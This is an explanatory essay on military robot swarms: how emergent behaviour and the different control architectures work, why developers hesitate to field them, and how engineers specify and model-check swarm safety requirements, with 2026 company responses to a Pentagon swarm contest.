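# Verifying emergent swarm behaviour before military use, and the case for strict limits

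## Swarms, emergent behaviour and ensemble-level control

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another towards a shared goal. The idea comes from animals. An ant colony can build and forage without a leader, on a scale far beyond any single ant. Engineers have built swarms of small ground robots, boats and drones, mostly for jobs over large areas, such as searching a disaster site or patrolling a border. Armed forces want them for the same jobs and others, including overwhelming an enemy's air defences.

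Before a military fields a system, somebody has to judge whether it will behave acceptably. For a single drone, engineers can examine the program and test the machine that runs it. A swarm is harder to judge because the behaviour that matters belongs to the group, and in the most decentralized designs it arises from the robots' reactions to one another rather than from explicit instructions. This difficulty underlies the argument for strict limits on where and how militaries may use such swarms.

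### What counts as a swarm

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines swarms as multi-robot systems whose robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. This is a working definition, because the field has not agreed on one. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others want at least forty.

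This definition depends mainly on coordination between the robots. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip maker Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, a record at the time. An external computer commanded every drone, and the drones made no decisions of their own, so by this definition they were a large number of individually flown drones, not a swarm. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, likewise distinguishes a "deluge" from a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes swarms by how operators control them. In an ordinary multi-robot system, operators control each unit separately, whereas the operator of a swarm steers the whole group or a part of it. She suggests the name "proto-swarm" for an attack by many machines that do not coordinate among themselves.

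The distinction affects flight planning. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones work out their paths in the air, so no such plans could exist. The planners had to think instead about a box of airspace in which the drones would operate.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) defines a swarm by the process that produces its motion, so an onlooker cannot always tell a swarm from an imitation. The paper compares the about 75,000 rubber ducks that float down a Chicago river in an annual race, a drone show in the shape of a bird, and a flock of starlings. All three produce orderly group motion, but only the starlings meet the paper's criteria, which require each member to sense its surroundings, act on what it senses and influence the others,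 with no designated leader. These criteria are stricter than UNIDIR's definition and would exclude any swarm with a leader or with very different kinds of robot. The wider definition is more useful for judging military systems, since a buyer has to check a swarm with a leader just as carefully as one without.

### How group behaviour emerges

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between robots and is not programmed into any one of them. Flocking is the standard example. Reynolds's 1987 paper *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* described a way to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. Each simulated bird follows three rules: steer away from anything too close, match the direction of nearby birds, and steer towards the middle of the nearby group. A flock forms even though each bird perceives only a few neighbours and has no information about the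 flock as a whole. The flock can also split to pass an obstacle, although the program contains no instruction to split.

Robots can produce a recognizable pattern with even less. Vega and Nowzari describe robots that have no memory, move forward at a constant speed, and carry a single sensor that reads 1 if another robot is in the cone of view ahead and 0 if not. Each robot turns as sharply as it can in one direction when its sensor reads 1 and in the other direction when it reads 0. Under the right conditions, robots that start in random positions end up circling in a ring.

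To say when the ring has formed, the two researchers use a score. They measure how far each robot is from the centre of the group and calculate

(farthest distance − nearest distance) ÷ nearest distance,

which is zero for a perfect circle. In one simulation the robots needed about 100 seconds to reach the level that counts as a ring, although every robot had followed the turning rule from the start.

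A reader of that rule would have trouble guessing that it makes a ring, let alone how wide the ring would be or how long it would take to form. Usually somebody has to run the system to find out. Vega and Nowzari class this as weak emergence, in which the parts plainly produce the whole but the steps in between are unclear.

They also point out that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The ring could come from robots fixed to a turning wheel, robots on preset paths, or robots that calculate their spacing from a centre point. These systems can look identical in controlled conditions but behave very differently when disturbed. A video of drones holding formation is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in a gale or after losing a third of their number.

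### Four ways to control a swarm

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish command (the order the human gives), control (how that order becomes tasks for particular robots) and coordination (how the robots work together to carry out those tasks). An earlier scheme by Scharre, in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), put control and coordination on a single scale, from a central planner to robots that only react to each other, and Verbruggen uses much the same scale. Separating control from coordination makes it easier to describe real designs, which are likely to mix methods.

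The UNIDIR study describes four control architectures. Suppose that an operator wants thirty drones to find a truck in a valley.

Under **centralized control**, one drone receives the order and acts as the controller. It divides up the valley and instructs the other drones, which collaborate only through it, much as an air traffic control centre coordinates aircraft flown by their pilots. Losing an ordinary drone leaves the swarm with one fewer searcher, but losing the controller can cripple the whole swarm unless the designers have arranged a succession, for instance by passing control to the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Only drones capable of leading can take over. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call a centrally controlled group a swarm.

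Under **hierarchical control**, the order goes to several squad leaders, who each work out the details for their own squad. A big swarm may have more layers of leaders above them. Losing one leader should disrupt one squad and leave the rest searching, and the swarm depends less on any single communications link. The drawback is that orders take longer to pass down as the swarm grows, so the arrangement is said to work best in small groups.

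With **ensemble-level control**, the operator broadcasts one command to the whole swarm, and the robots decide how to carry it out. For example, thirty drones might all receive the command "find the truck" and then settle among themselves which drone searches where. No drone has a special role, so if one is lost, the others can take over its share. The method needs little bandwidth and suits missions with many unknowns. However, the operator cannot know in advance exactly what each drone will do.

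In **behavioural control**, every drone carries the same library of behaviours, programmed by engineers before the mission, and the operator selects one. The drones might run "search" and then switch to "track" when one of them spots the truck. They move and avoid obstacles by themselves, but the designers have already settled the general form of the response. Again, the swarm has no leader to lose. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the library to the standard operating procedures that soldiers follow. Like those procedures, it may hold nothing suitable for a situation that nobody foresaw. Verbruggen expects such "playbooks" to be the most common way of controlling swarms on the battlefield, and adds that they embody the designers' intentions, not the operator's.

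### Emergent coordination

Once the order has arrived, the robots must divide up the tasks. They can follow a leader, vote, bid for tasks in an auction, or weigh the costs and rewards of possible actions against a common goal. In emergent coordination, by contrast, the robots react to what their neighbours do, with no leader and no explicit plan. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed compared it to a jazz ensemble, in which each musician responds to what the others are playing. Instead of sending messages, the robots can watch one another, as fish in a school do, or change the environment in ways that others respond to, as termites do when they build.

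Designers have an obvious reason to combine emergent behaviour with ensemble-level control. A broadcast gives thirty drones the same goal but no individual roles, so the swarm needs a way to turn one order into thirty different flights. Drones that react to their neighbours can do this without a leader or radio traffic inside the swarm. Scharre points out that swarms that coordinate indirectly, like flocks or herds, are immune to direct jamming of their communications.

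Ensemble-level control does not require emergent coordination. In theory, any coordination method can go with any architecture, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think voting and auctions are perhaps the most common methods under ensemble-level control. But behaviour is hardest to foresee when ensemble-level control and emergent coordination are combined, because the operator has left the details open and there is no plan or auction result to inspect. Engineers know what each robot can do because they built it, yet predicting what the collective will do becomes "incredibly difficult". Many developers were particularly uneasy about putting this combination into military use.

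### What each architecture gives up

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the architectures on five attributes. In outline, their comparison comes out as follows.

| Attribute | Meaning | Centralized and hierarchical | Ensemble-level | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Ability to carry on when robots fail or communications drop out | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Predictability | How well the operator can foresee the way the swarm will carry out a task | Higher | Lower | Higher than ensemble-level |
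| Influence | The operator's ability to step in and change what the swarm is doing | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Speed | How quickly the swarm processes a command and acts on it | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Sophistication | How technically advanced the system is | Lower | Higher | Higher |

These rankings are the authors' relative judgements, not measurements. They are based on a literature review, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts, when no military swarm was yet operational. The authors devised the five attributes themselves, and the comparison assumes that everything else, such as the swarm's size and surroundings, stays the same.

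Centralized control is predictable because the human gives fairly detailed orders, which pass through a single controller to the other robots. Dependence on that controller also makes the swarm fragile. Simpler architectures are generally more predictable, but behavioural control is predictable despite its complexity, at least while events stay within its library. No architecture in the table is best on every measure, so the choice depends on the mission. Resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, while a commander attacking soft targets (those with little protection) may care more about predictability.

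The ranking for speed is open to some doubt. Ensemble-level control does well if speed is measured by how soon the robots start to act, because a broadcast reaches every robot without passing through a leader. But Scharre observes that a decentralized swarm may need several rounds of adjustment to arrive at the best solution, and that central planning may reach a good-enough one sooner. Verbruggen likewise reports that swarms can take quite some time to reach the desired state after a command. The circling robots, for example, obeyed their rule at once but took 100 seconds to form a ring.

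### Verification, validation and trust

Judging whether a swarm is fit for use involves verification, validation and trust. Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does its intended job in the real environment. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, and it is well calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current situation.

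An invented case shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose an army wants a moving cordon of robots around a helicopter landing site, and its engineers use the turning rule described above. They require the robots to form a near-perfect ring within three minutes of release on flat, empty ground. The robots do so in every trial, so the swarm passes verification. Then the army tries the swarm on a farm, where the sensor gives the same reading for a sheep as for another robot. The robots circle about among the sheep and no ring forms. The swarm has failed validation, although it still meets its requirement, which covered only empty ground.

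Officers can trust a swarm too much or too little. One who watched the successful trials might send the helicopter to the farm regardless. Another, on ground where the swarm does work, might see the robots wandering during the first minute and call off the operation.

Checking the robots on the farm one at a time would not have helped, because every robot turned exactly as its program required. Verbruggen writes that engineers can verify and validate each robot, but they cannot verify and validate the collective from how they programmed its members.

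## Why developers hesitate to put ensemble-level control into military use

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggested that uncertainty in predicting a swarm's behaviour, or even in understanding it afterwards, "seems to be one reason" many developers were concerned about military swarms, especially those that combine ensemble-level control with emergent coordination. Because a collective is difficult to check, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also expected "strict limits" on the military use of swarms unless people can verify and trust the emergent behaviour in the situations where the swarm will operate.

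The expectation of strict limits is a forecast, not a recommendation. It goes back to a 2018 book chapter on swarm intelligence, which was not about weapons and covered any system in which many simple agents solve a problem together, including software that routes network traffic. The chapter's reasoning was that nobody will use such a system where lives are at stake unless its behaviour is predictable, at least within acceptable bounds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli applied this reasoning to armed forces but presented the conclusion as likely rather than certain.

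Verification alone would not settle whether to trust a swarm. The same chapter compares two swarms that search for disaster survivors. One finds 90% of them and is guaranteed to injure nobody, while the other finds 99% but has a 10% chance of injuring a survivor. Even if engineers established all these figures beyond doubt, people would still disagree about which swarm to send.

The remark about developers is also cautious. It refers to "many" developers without giving a number, to concern rather than refusal, and to uncertainty as one reason among others. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe several other obstacles to military use, including jamming, hacking, cost and a shortage of realistic places to test.

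### Whom the UNIDIR researchers asked

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed experts and reviewed the literature between October and December 2019, and held a focus group in Washington on 3 December. They list 24 experts in their annex and mention five more who wished to remain anonymous.

Twelve of the named experts worked at civilian universities, mostly in robotics or engineering. Six worked for armed forces or defence research bodies, such as the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Four came from think tanks and two were journalists. None of the named experts worked for a weapons manufacturer, though some of the five anonymous experts may have.

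These people were well placed to explain how swarms work and what remained unsolved. One, for example, thought that humans were still a long way from interacting intuitively with swarms of close to 250 robots, the size a DARPA programme was pursuing. But the group is a poor basis for estimating how common an opinion is, because the researchers did not draw a random sample or report how many people held each view. Their sentence about developers also has no footnote linking it to particular interviews. "Many developers" could therefore mean most of the roboticists they met or only a handful.

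The interviews also cannot show that unpredictability causes the concern. A roboticist who dislikes weapons work may mention unpredictability too, and the focus group met to discuss human control, a subject likely to bring up unpredictability. The experts are not independent of the other literature on swarms either. Scharre and Verbruggen, who have both written about the difficulty of controlling swarms, are on the list, so their agreement with the study adds less than agreement from outsiders would.

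### From local rules to reluctance

Suppose thirty drones are searching a valley for a truck. Their designers want the group to search the whole valley, but the rules they write are for a single drone: avoid collisions, stay within reach of your neighbours, and move towards anything that looks like a truck or towards neighbours that seem to have found one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out group behaviour from individual rules, so the designers have to try out rules and adjust them.

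Twenty drones, each following its rules, gather over a farmyard and leave the northern end unsearched. One drone has misclassified a tractor as a truck, the drones near it have moved closer, and their neighbours have followed.

An engineer who reviews the drones' logs may find the cause of the swarm's behaviour. Or she may find no faulty decision in any of the thirty logs, and then she cannot tell whether the swarm will do the same thing in the next valley. Even if she finds the cause, she cannot correct the group directly. She can only change the rules or settings of the individual drones, for instance by weakening their attraction to their neighbours. A small change like this can make the swarm behave very differently, so she then has to test the whole swarm again.

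A developer in this position cannot assure a commander that the swarm will behave as intended, and may be unable to explain a failure or show that a fix has worked. A failure with unarmed drones wastes an afternoon, but the farmer might be dead if the drones had been looking for something to attack.

Developers have most reason to hesitate when a swarm's behaviour is hard both to predict and to explain. Engineers are used to failures that nobody foresaw, and they learn from them if somebody can find the cause. A swarm that surprises its designers but leaves a clear account of what happened is in much the same position as a new aircraft. The case for hesitating also depends on the alternative, since a commander who would otherwise have to send soldiers may accept a swarm that its designers would prefer to keep in the laboratory.

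### Is emergent behaviour unpredictable?

The first step in this argument may be the weakest. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, some participants argued that autonomous swarms would be inherently unpredictable. If that were true, engineering could not remove the problem.

This view has a theoretical basis. Goldstein (2005) calls emergent phenomena radically novel, meaning "neither predictable nor deducible from antecedent conditions". In an earlier article, *Emergence as a Construct*, written as a prelude to studying emergence in organizations, he argues that complex systems are nonlinear, so a small cause can have a large effect, and that their equations have no exact solution that would give the future state directly. He concludes that some unpredictability will remain even in principle, however much scientists learn.

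Goldstein qualifies this using the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He writes that a pattern in the game is absolutely unpredictable only the first time somebody observes it. By the same logic, a test team that has watched drones crowd over a farmyard can expect them to do it again, although a new setting may still produce behaviour nobody has seen.

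The lack of an exact solution also proves less than Goldstein suggests. The equations for the Sun, Earth and Moon have no general solution of that kind either, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead by calculating the motion step by step. Small errors can grow much faster in a swarm than in the solar system, which limits how far ahead a calculation is useful but does not rule out all prediction.

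A computer scientist, Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, takes a more favourable view of swarms. He sorts emergence by the feedback between a whole and its parts:

- **Simple emergence.** Each part has a fixed role, as in a clock, and the whole does not alter what the parts do. The result is predictable.
- **Weak emergence.** The members form a group, and the group in turn influences its members, as in a flock of birds or an ant colony. The result is predictable in principle, but not in every detail.
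- **Multiple emergence.** The system has many feedback loops, or it learns and adapts. The result is chaotic or cannot be predicted at all.
- **Strong emergence.** Nobody can reduce the whole to the effects of its parts, even in principle, and nobody can predict it in principle either.

Swarms fall under weak emergence, where Vega and Nowzari also put their circling robots.

This is a classification, not an experimental result, so it cannot show that any particular swarm is predictable, but it does suggest which designs deserve more suspicion. Fromm notes that weak emergence is usually stable because negative feedback damps disturbances. When members imitate one another, the feedback can be positive, and a small fluctuation may grow, as in a stock-market bubble or among the drones over the farmyard.

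Learning makes matters worse because, on Fromm's scheme, it would move a swarm from weak to multiple emergence and make its behaviour less predictable. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, ask whether a real-world swarm should follow fixed rules or learn and adapt. An armed force still has a strong reason to want learning, since its enemy will change tactics.

Emergent behaviour is harder to predict in practice than in principle. Researchers can sometimes predict whether a group will form a swarm, but the details of its motion are much harder to predict, particularly near the boundary between two patterns. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts regard emergent behaviour as inherently unpredictable, while others think that people can predict certain simple behaviours but struggle with the details.

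A buyer does not need most of those details. For the search of the valley, the buyer wants to know that no drone will stray into the next valley and that the swarm will cover nearly all of this one. A swarm can meet both conditions even if its exact movements are unpredictable. The claim that swarms are inherently unpredictable is therefore too strong, and the argument requires only that nobody has yet shown, for a given swarm and place, that the behaviour will stay within acceptable bounds.

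### Engineers who think the problem is solvable

Some swarm engineers think they can supply this evidence. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and two colleagues argued in 2005 that validating a swarm need be no more complex than validating any other complex system. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) still holds that engineers can make swarms safe and dependable, though by different methods. Swarm designers want emergent properties, which in most machines are bugs to be fixed. Swarm behaviour also typically involves chance, which makes swarms harder to design.

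The proposal adds checks on the whole swarm to the usual checks on each robot. Engineers would run trials in simulation, then with real robots and operators, and return to the design if a test failed. After deployment, a board with the power to order changes would watch the swarm closely for a probationary period. The length of that period would depend on how often the swarm did something unexpected. This approach is sensible because nobody can fully predict the swarm's behaviour, and testing may not eliminate every surprise.

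Winfield and colleagues base their confidence on methods, not yet on a record of use. They know of no commercial swarm in real-world operation and no research specifically on investigating swarm accidents. Comparing swarms with other complex systems offers limited reassurance, because those systems fail too, and investigators have had decades of practice in finding out why.

Their framework builds on *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020), which proposes ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm in the real world. Six of the questions form three pairs, each covering the same danger in a single robot and in the swarm.

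| Issue | Individual robot | Whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | | Is this an ethical use of a swarm? |
| Law | | Does the swarm comply with the laws and regulations that apply? |
| Accountability | | Is there a way to analyse the swarm's failures? |
| User interaction | | Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? |
| Physical harm | Can a robot injure people or animals, or damage the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour do so? |
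| Unsafe behaviour | Can a robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Security | Can an attacker hack a robot? | Can an attacker subvert the emergent behaviour? |

The engineer in the valley lacked a way to diagnose the failure and a way to stop it, and the questions on accountability and user interaction address both. A developer who cannot answer them has a specific reason to hold back, which is more useful than a general unease about emergence. But the questions do not set a standard for a satisfactory answer, such as how many failures an engineer must be able to explain.

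The checklist also fits armed swarms badly. An attack swarm is supposed to cause physical harm, so the relevant question is whether it will harm the wrong people. Winfield and colleagues discuss warfare only as a possible misuse of firefighting drones. They rate that risk as high and say such a use would need its own ethical risk assessment.

Hauert, who worked on both the checklist and the 2025 framework, is less optimistic about the field's progress in her paper with Garzón Ramos. They describe designing large swarms for real-world use as "a mess", a term from management theory for problems too entangled to solve one at a time. It is much harder than finding rules that produce one behaviour in a laboratory, because designers must also deal with unpredictable surroundings, other machines, people, regulation and cost. They are writing about civil uses, where nobody is trying to make the swarm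 fail, and they call for technology to monitor, explain and verify what swarms do.

### What companies said in 2026

In early 2026 several AI companies had to decide whether to work on military swarms. The Pentagon had opened a six-month competition with a $100 million prize for software that lets a person control an autonomous drone swarm by voice. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, true military swarming was still largely unproven in combat.

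A spoken order to a whole swarm is close to ensemble-level control. According to DroneDJ (2026), this is difficult because jamming and limited bandwidth force each drone to carry its own computing power and act semi-independently, and because turning one order into coordinated action by dozens or hundreds of drones is far more complex than programming a fixed path.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's role was limited to technology that would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targeting. This keeps the company away from the weapon, but the translation still matters because, under ensemble-level control, a mistranslated order would reach every drone at once. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli had already identified the language of command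 as a central difficulty, because it must be precise enough for the robots and simple enough for an operator who cannot program.

In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. The company accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. TechCentral.ie quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving a different reason for refusing mass domestic surveillance, which he called a violation of fundamental rights. Better models could therefore remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the one to surveillance.

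Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose insults appear in the headline, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. His complaint is about who should decide how the models are used and doesn't address whether they are reliable enough.

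Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal to the swarm competition during the dispute, so it was not refusing military work in general. The proposal is compatible with its objection if a person still chooses the targets. The objection also has little to do with swarming, because an AI model that misidentifies targets is dangerous even in a single drone. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that a leading developer doubted the reliability of autonomous weapons in 2026, but weak evidence for the concern about emergent behaviour that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported.

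Google's decision is harder to interpret. The company told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the competition, although its proposal was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that an internal ethics review preceded the decision. Such a review might object that a swarm is unreliable or that the company should not help build weapons at all, so one can infer little from the withdrawal alone about what Google thought of the technology.

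Drone manufacturers have tended to advertise what their swarms can do. In 2019 the Turkish company STM claimed in a video that its Kargu drones could strike a target together. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli responded that such videos leave many questions about communication, navigation and coordination unanswered. In the 2026 competition, OpenAI supported a bid led by the defence technology company Applied Intuition. A company that enters a competition probably thinks it can build the system, but it may not consider the system ready for war.

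Some opponents of military swarms worry instead that the technology will work. In 2017, during a United Nations meeting on weapons, campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film about malicious actors using armed drones. Better verification would not address this worry, because a more dependable swarm would also be a more dependable weapon for a murderer.

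## Stating what the swarm must do and checking it on a model

Nobody can show that a swarm stays within acceptable bounds until someone has written those bounds down as precise requirements. Engineers can then check a mathematical model of the swarm against the requirements before they fly anything. This check can cover every case in the model, which no number of flights could do, but not anything the model leaves out.

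### Safety and liveness

Requirements come in two basic kinds. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as a robot entering a forbidden zone. A liveness property is a statement that something wanted eventually happens, such as the robots finishing a search.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for a swarm that runs a cloakroom, collecting, storing and returning jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One is that fewer than 10% of the robots must be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for more than ten seconds. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds that no robot may ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber strip around that zone.

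These are all safety properties, and a single observation, such as a robot in the red zone at 9.14 pm, can refute one. No amount of watching can refute the liveness property that every guest eventually gets a jacket back, since the jacket may still turn up tomorrow. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a deadline. "Every guest gets the jacket within ten minutes" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, and it is also closer to what the guests want.

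A swarm needs both kinds of requirement. Cloakroom robots that never leave the delivery site would keep the fire exit clear and obey the 10% rule without delivering any jackets.

### Why requirements on single robots do not add up

Engineers can specify a single robot in the conventional way, but *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) lists specifying a swarm's emergent behaviour as an open problem. International safety standards for robots do not help much, because they cover robots individually.

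One cloakroom rule limits each robot to 0.25 metres per second when it is within three metres of a guest, and an engineer can check that on one robot. Another applies to the swarm as a whole, which must come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. If twenty robots make one approach each in that time, the swarm has broken the rule even though no robot has done anything unusual. The swarm can break the 10% rule in a similar way. A robot is right to stop when another blocks its path, but robots that keep stopping for one another can form a jam.

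A failure in a single robot can also spread through its neighbours and become a hazard for the whole swarm, according to Abeywickrama and colleagues. *AERoS* therefore includes requirements for a swarm that is partly broken. For example, the increase in high-impact collisions must stay below 0.1% when half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels.

Rules stated as percentages need care when a swarm is small. The 2024 cloakroom study used five robots, so one stationary robot was 20% of the swarm and the 10% rule allowed none. With twenty robots, the same rule allows one. A swarm that loses robots during a mission can therefore break a percentage rule even if the remaining robots behave as before.

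### The six stages of AERoS

*AERoS* is a process for building up evidence that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. It adapts AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on the safety of machine-learning components. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers identify the hazards, such as robots blocking an important route, describe the robots and their surroundings, and assign safety requirements to the swarm as a whole.
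2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits. The cloakroom limits cover performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment, for normal operation and for operation with faults.
3. **Data management.** They decide which conditions the tests must cover, how to measure success, and how much information each robot may hold or exchange. The cloakroom robots can communicate over five metres.
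4. **Modelling the emergent behaviour.** They choose rules for the individual robot, by hand, by copying nature or by artificial evolution, and test whether the group then does what they want.
5. **Verification.** They check each requirement by a method that suits it. A faulty wheel is hard to describe mathematically, so the researchers recommend simulation or physical tests for the rules about motor faults. For the 10% rule they prefer a mathematical model.
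6. **Deployment.** They install the rules on the real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test again in realistic settings with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

At each stage the engineers write an argument connecting the evidence to a claim about safety. Together these arguments form the safety case. If the engineers find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

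The process organizes the work but does not determine how safe the swarm must be. Abeywickrama and colleagues offer their cloakroom figures as examples, and say they have not yet published a worked example of the entire process. For a military swarm, someone with authority over the mission would have to choose the limits.

### A search swarm near a hospital

The later steps use an invented example in which twenty identical, unarmed drones search a valley for a missing vehicle. Each drone's controller is always in one of six states: searching, inspecting a possible find, tracking, avoiding a collision, returning or landing. The drones must stay out of a protected zone around a hospital in the valley. A mission counts as a violation if at least one drone enters the zone, and the requirement is less than one violation per 1,000 missions.

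This requirement can be divided among the drones. If each has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of straying into the zone during a mission, the chance that at least one does is below 1 in 1,000. This is true even if the drones influence one another, because the chance that at least one strays is never greater than the sum of the individual chances.

But the 1 in 20,000 figure must be for a drone flying with the other nineteen. A drone that never goes near the hospital when flying alone may still follow its neighbours there if one of them mistakes an ambulance for the missing vehicle, so figures for drones flying alone don't give engineers a figure for the swarm.

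### How a model checker works

Model checking automatically searches every state of a mathematical model to see whether a property holds. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applied it to the alpha algorithm, a simple method of keeping a swarm together. Each robot moves forward and regularly calls its neighbours by short-range radio. If the number that answer falls below a threshold called alpha, the robot turns round, because it is probably leaving the swarm. Once enough neighbours answer again, it turns in a random direction, which prevents the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

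The check went as follows:

1. The researchers described one robot as a finite-state machine, which is a list of the modes it can be in and the conditions for moving between them.
2. They simplified the world. A real robot can be at any point and face in any direction, which gives infinitely many states. The model robots moved on a small grid, at first 5 × 5 squares, and faced north, south, east or west. A robot that left one edge of the grid reappeared at the opposite edge.
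3. They wrote the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time.
4. The software combined one copy of the machine for each robot and searched every possible sequence of moves from every permitted starting arrangement.
5. If the property failed, the software produced a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks it. The researchers then had to work out whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in their model.

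The basic terms of temporal logic are "always", written G for globally, and "eventually", written F for future. Let *z* mean that a drone is in the hospital zone, and *s* that the drones have searched the whole valley. Then

G not *z*

is the safety property that no drone is ever in the zone, and

F *s*

is the liveness property that the drones eventually finish the search. The terms can be combined. G F *c*, or "always eventually *c*", means that *c* keeps becoming true again, however often it stops being true. Dixon and colleagues required this of every robot, with *c* meaning that the robot is in contact with enough neighbours. A robot could lose the swarm as long as it always found it again.

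When the robots moved in step, the property held for two robots but failed for three. In one counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while a third starts beside them and drives south. The third robot loses contact after one step, turns round and follows. All the robots move at the same speed, so it stays two rows behind for ever, out of contact because its radio reaches only one row. The leading pair are still in contact with each other, so neither turns back.

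This shows a designer which rule is at fault. A single neighbour satisfies the threshold, so a pair of robots does not wait for a straggler. Earlier work on the algorithm had found this weakness, and Dixon and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation. The model checker found it without anyone having to guess the right starting positions.

The 2024 cloakroom study used the model checker PRISM to test whether the red zone always stays empty. PRISM found a counterexample in which a robot enters the zone at step 11, about eleven seconds into the run. Abeywickrama and colleagues had built the model from the averaged results of 1,000 simulated trials, so the search was exhaustive only over what the simulations had recorded, not over everything the robots could do. This limitation matters little here because one violation is enough to show a failure, but it would have mattered a great deal if the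 check had found none.

### State explosion and counting

Each added robot multiplies the number of states. On the 5 × 5 grid, a robot running the alpha algorithm can occupy any of 25 squares, face any of four ways and be in either of two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states (200²), and three have 8 million (200³). The largest case that Dixon and colleagues list, three robots taking turns on an 8 × 8 grid, has 2.8 billion states.

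This growth is called state explosion. Most of the two-robot checks took less than two minutes on a desktop computer of the time, but some three-robot checks took several hours. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that experiments with models close to the real robot controllers had been feasible only for fewer than four robots.

Twenty drones with six controller states each have 6²⁰ joint states, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, even if the model ignores their positions. A program that examined a million states a second would need about 116 years to check them all. Model checkers can often handle many states at once, so this is not a hard limit, but each extra drone multiplies the number of joint states by six.

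Since the drones are identical, engineers can record only how many are in each state. "Twelve searching, five avoiding a collision and three returning" then replaces about seven million joint states that differ only in which drone is doing what. The number of ways to share *n* identical drones among *k* states is

(*n* + *k* − 1)! ÷ (*n*! × (*k* − 1)!),

which is 53,130 for twenty drones and six states. An ordinary computer can search that many quickly. The method is called a counting abstraction.

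Counting the drones in each state does not record which drone is where. The count is the same whether the five drones avoiding a collision are over open fields or bunched at the edge of the hospital zone, so engineers cannot state the hospital rule in this model. The cloakroom researchers had the same problem. They also counted robots in six states (searching, picking up and dropping off, each with its own collision-avoidance state), and had to add information from the simulations about when a robot was in the red or amber zone.

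Putting positions back into the model greatly increases the number of cases. If the engineers divide the valley into a 10 × 10 grid, each drone has 600 possible combinations of state and square, and even counting how many drones are in each combination, rather than tracking each drone, leaves about 2 × 10³⁷ cases. A cruder division may be enough. Splitting each of the six states into "near the hospital" and "elsewhere" gives twelve states and about 85 million cases. The engineers must then justify treating all drones near the hospital as alike, whether they are just outside the zone or half a kilometre away.

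### Adding probabilities

The hospital requirement allows rare violations, so a yes or no answer is not enough. In probabilistic model checking, engineers attach a probability to each change of state, and the software calculates how likely the whole model is to satisfy a property. They can write the requirement as

P < 0.001 [F *z*],

which means that the probability of any drone ever being in the zone during a mission is below 0.001.

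In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010), Konur, Dixon and Fisher used PRISM to study robots that forage for food. Each robot searches for an item, grabs it, carries it to a nest and rests, or goes home without food if it takes too long. By counting how many robots were in each of these five states, the researchers could analyse swarms of 100 to 500. At each step, equations determine how many robots move from one state to another. For example, if 200 are searching and the chance of finding food is 0.1, then 20 move on to grabbing.

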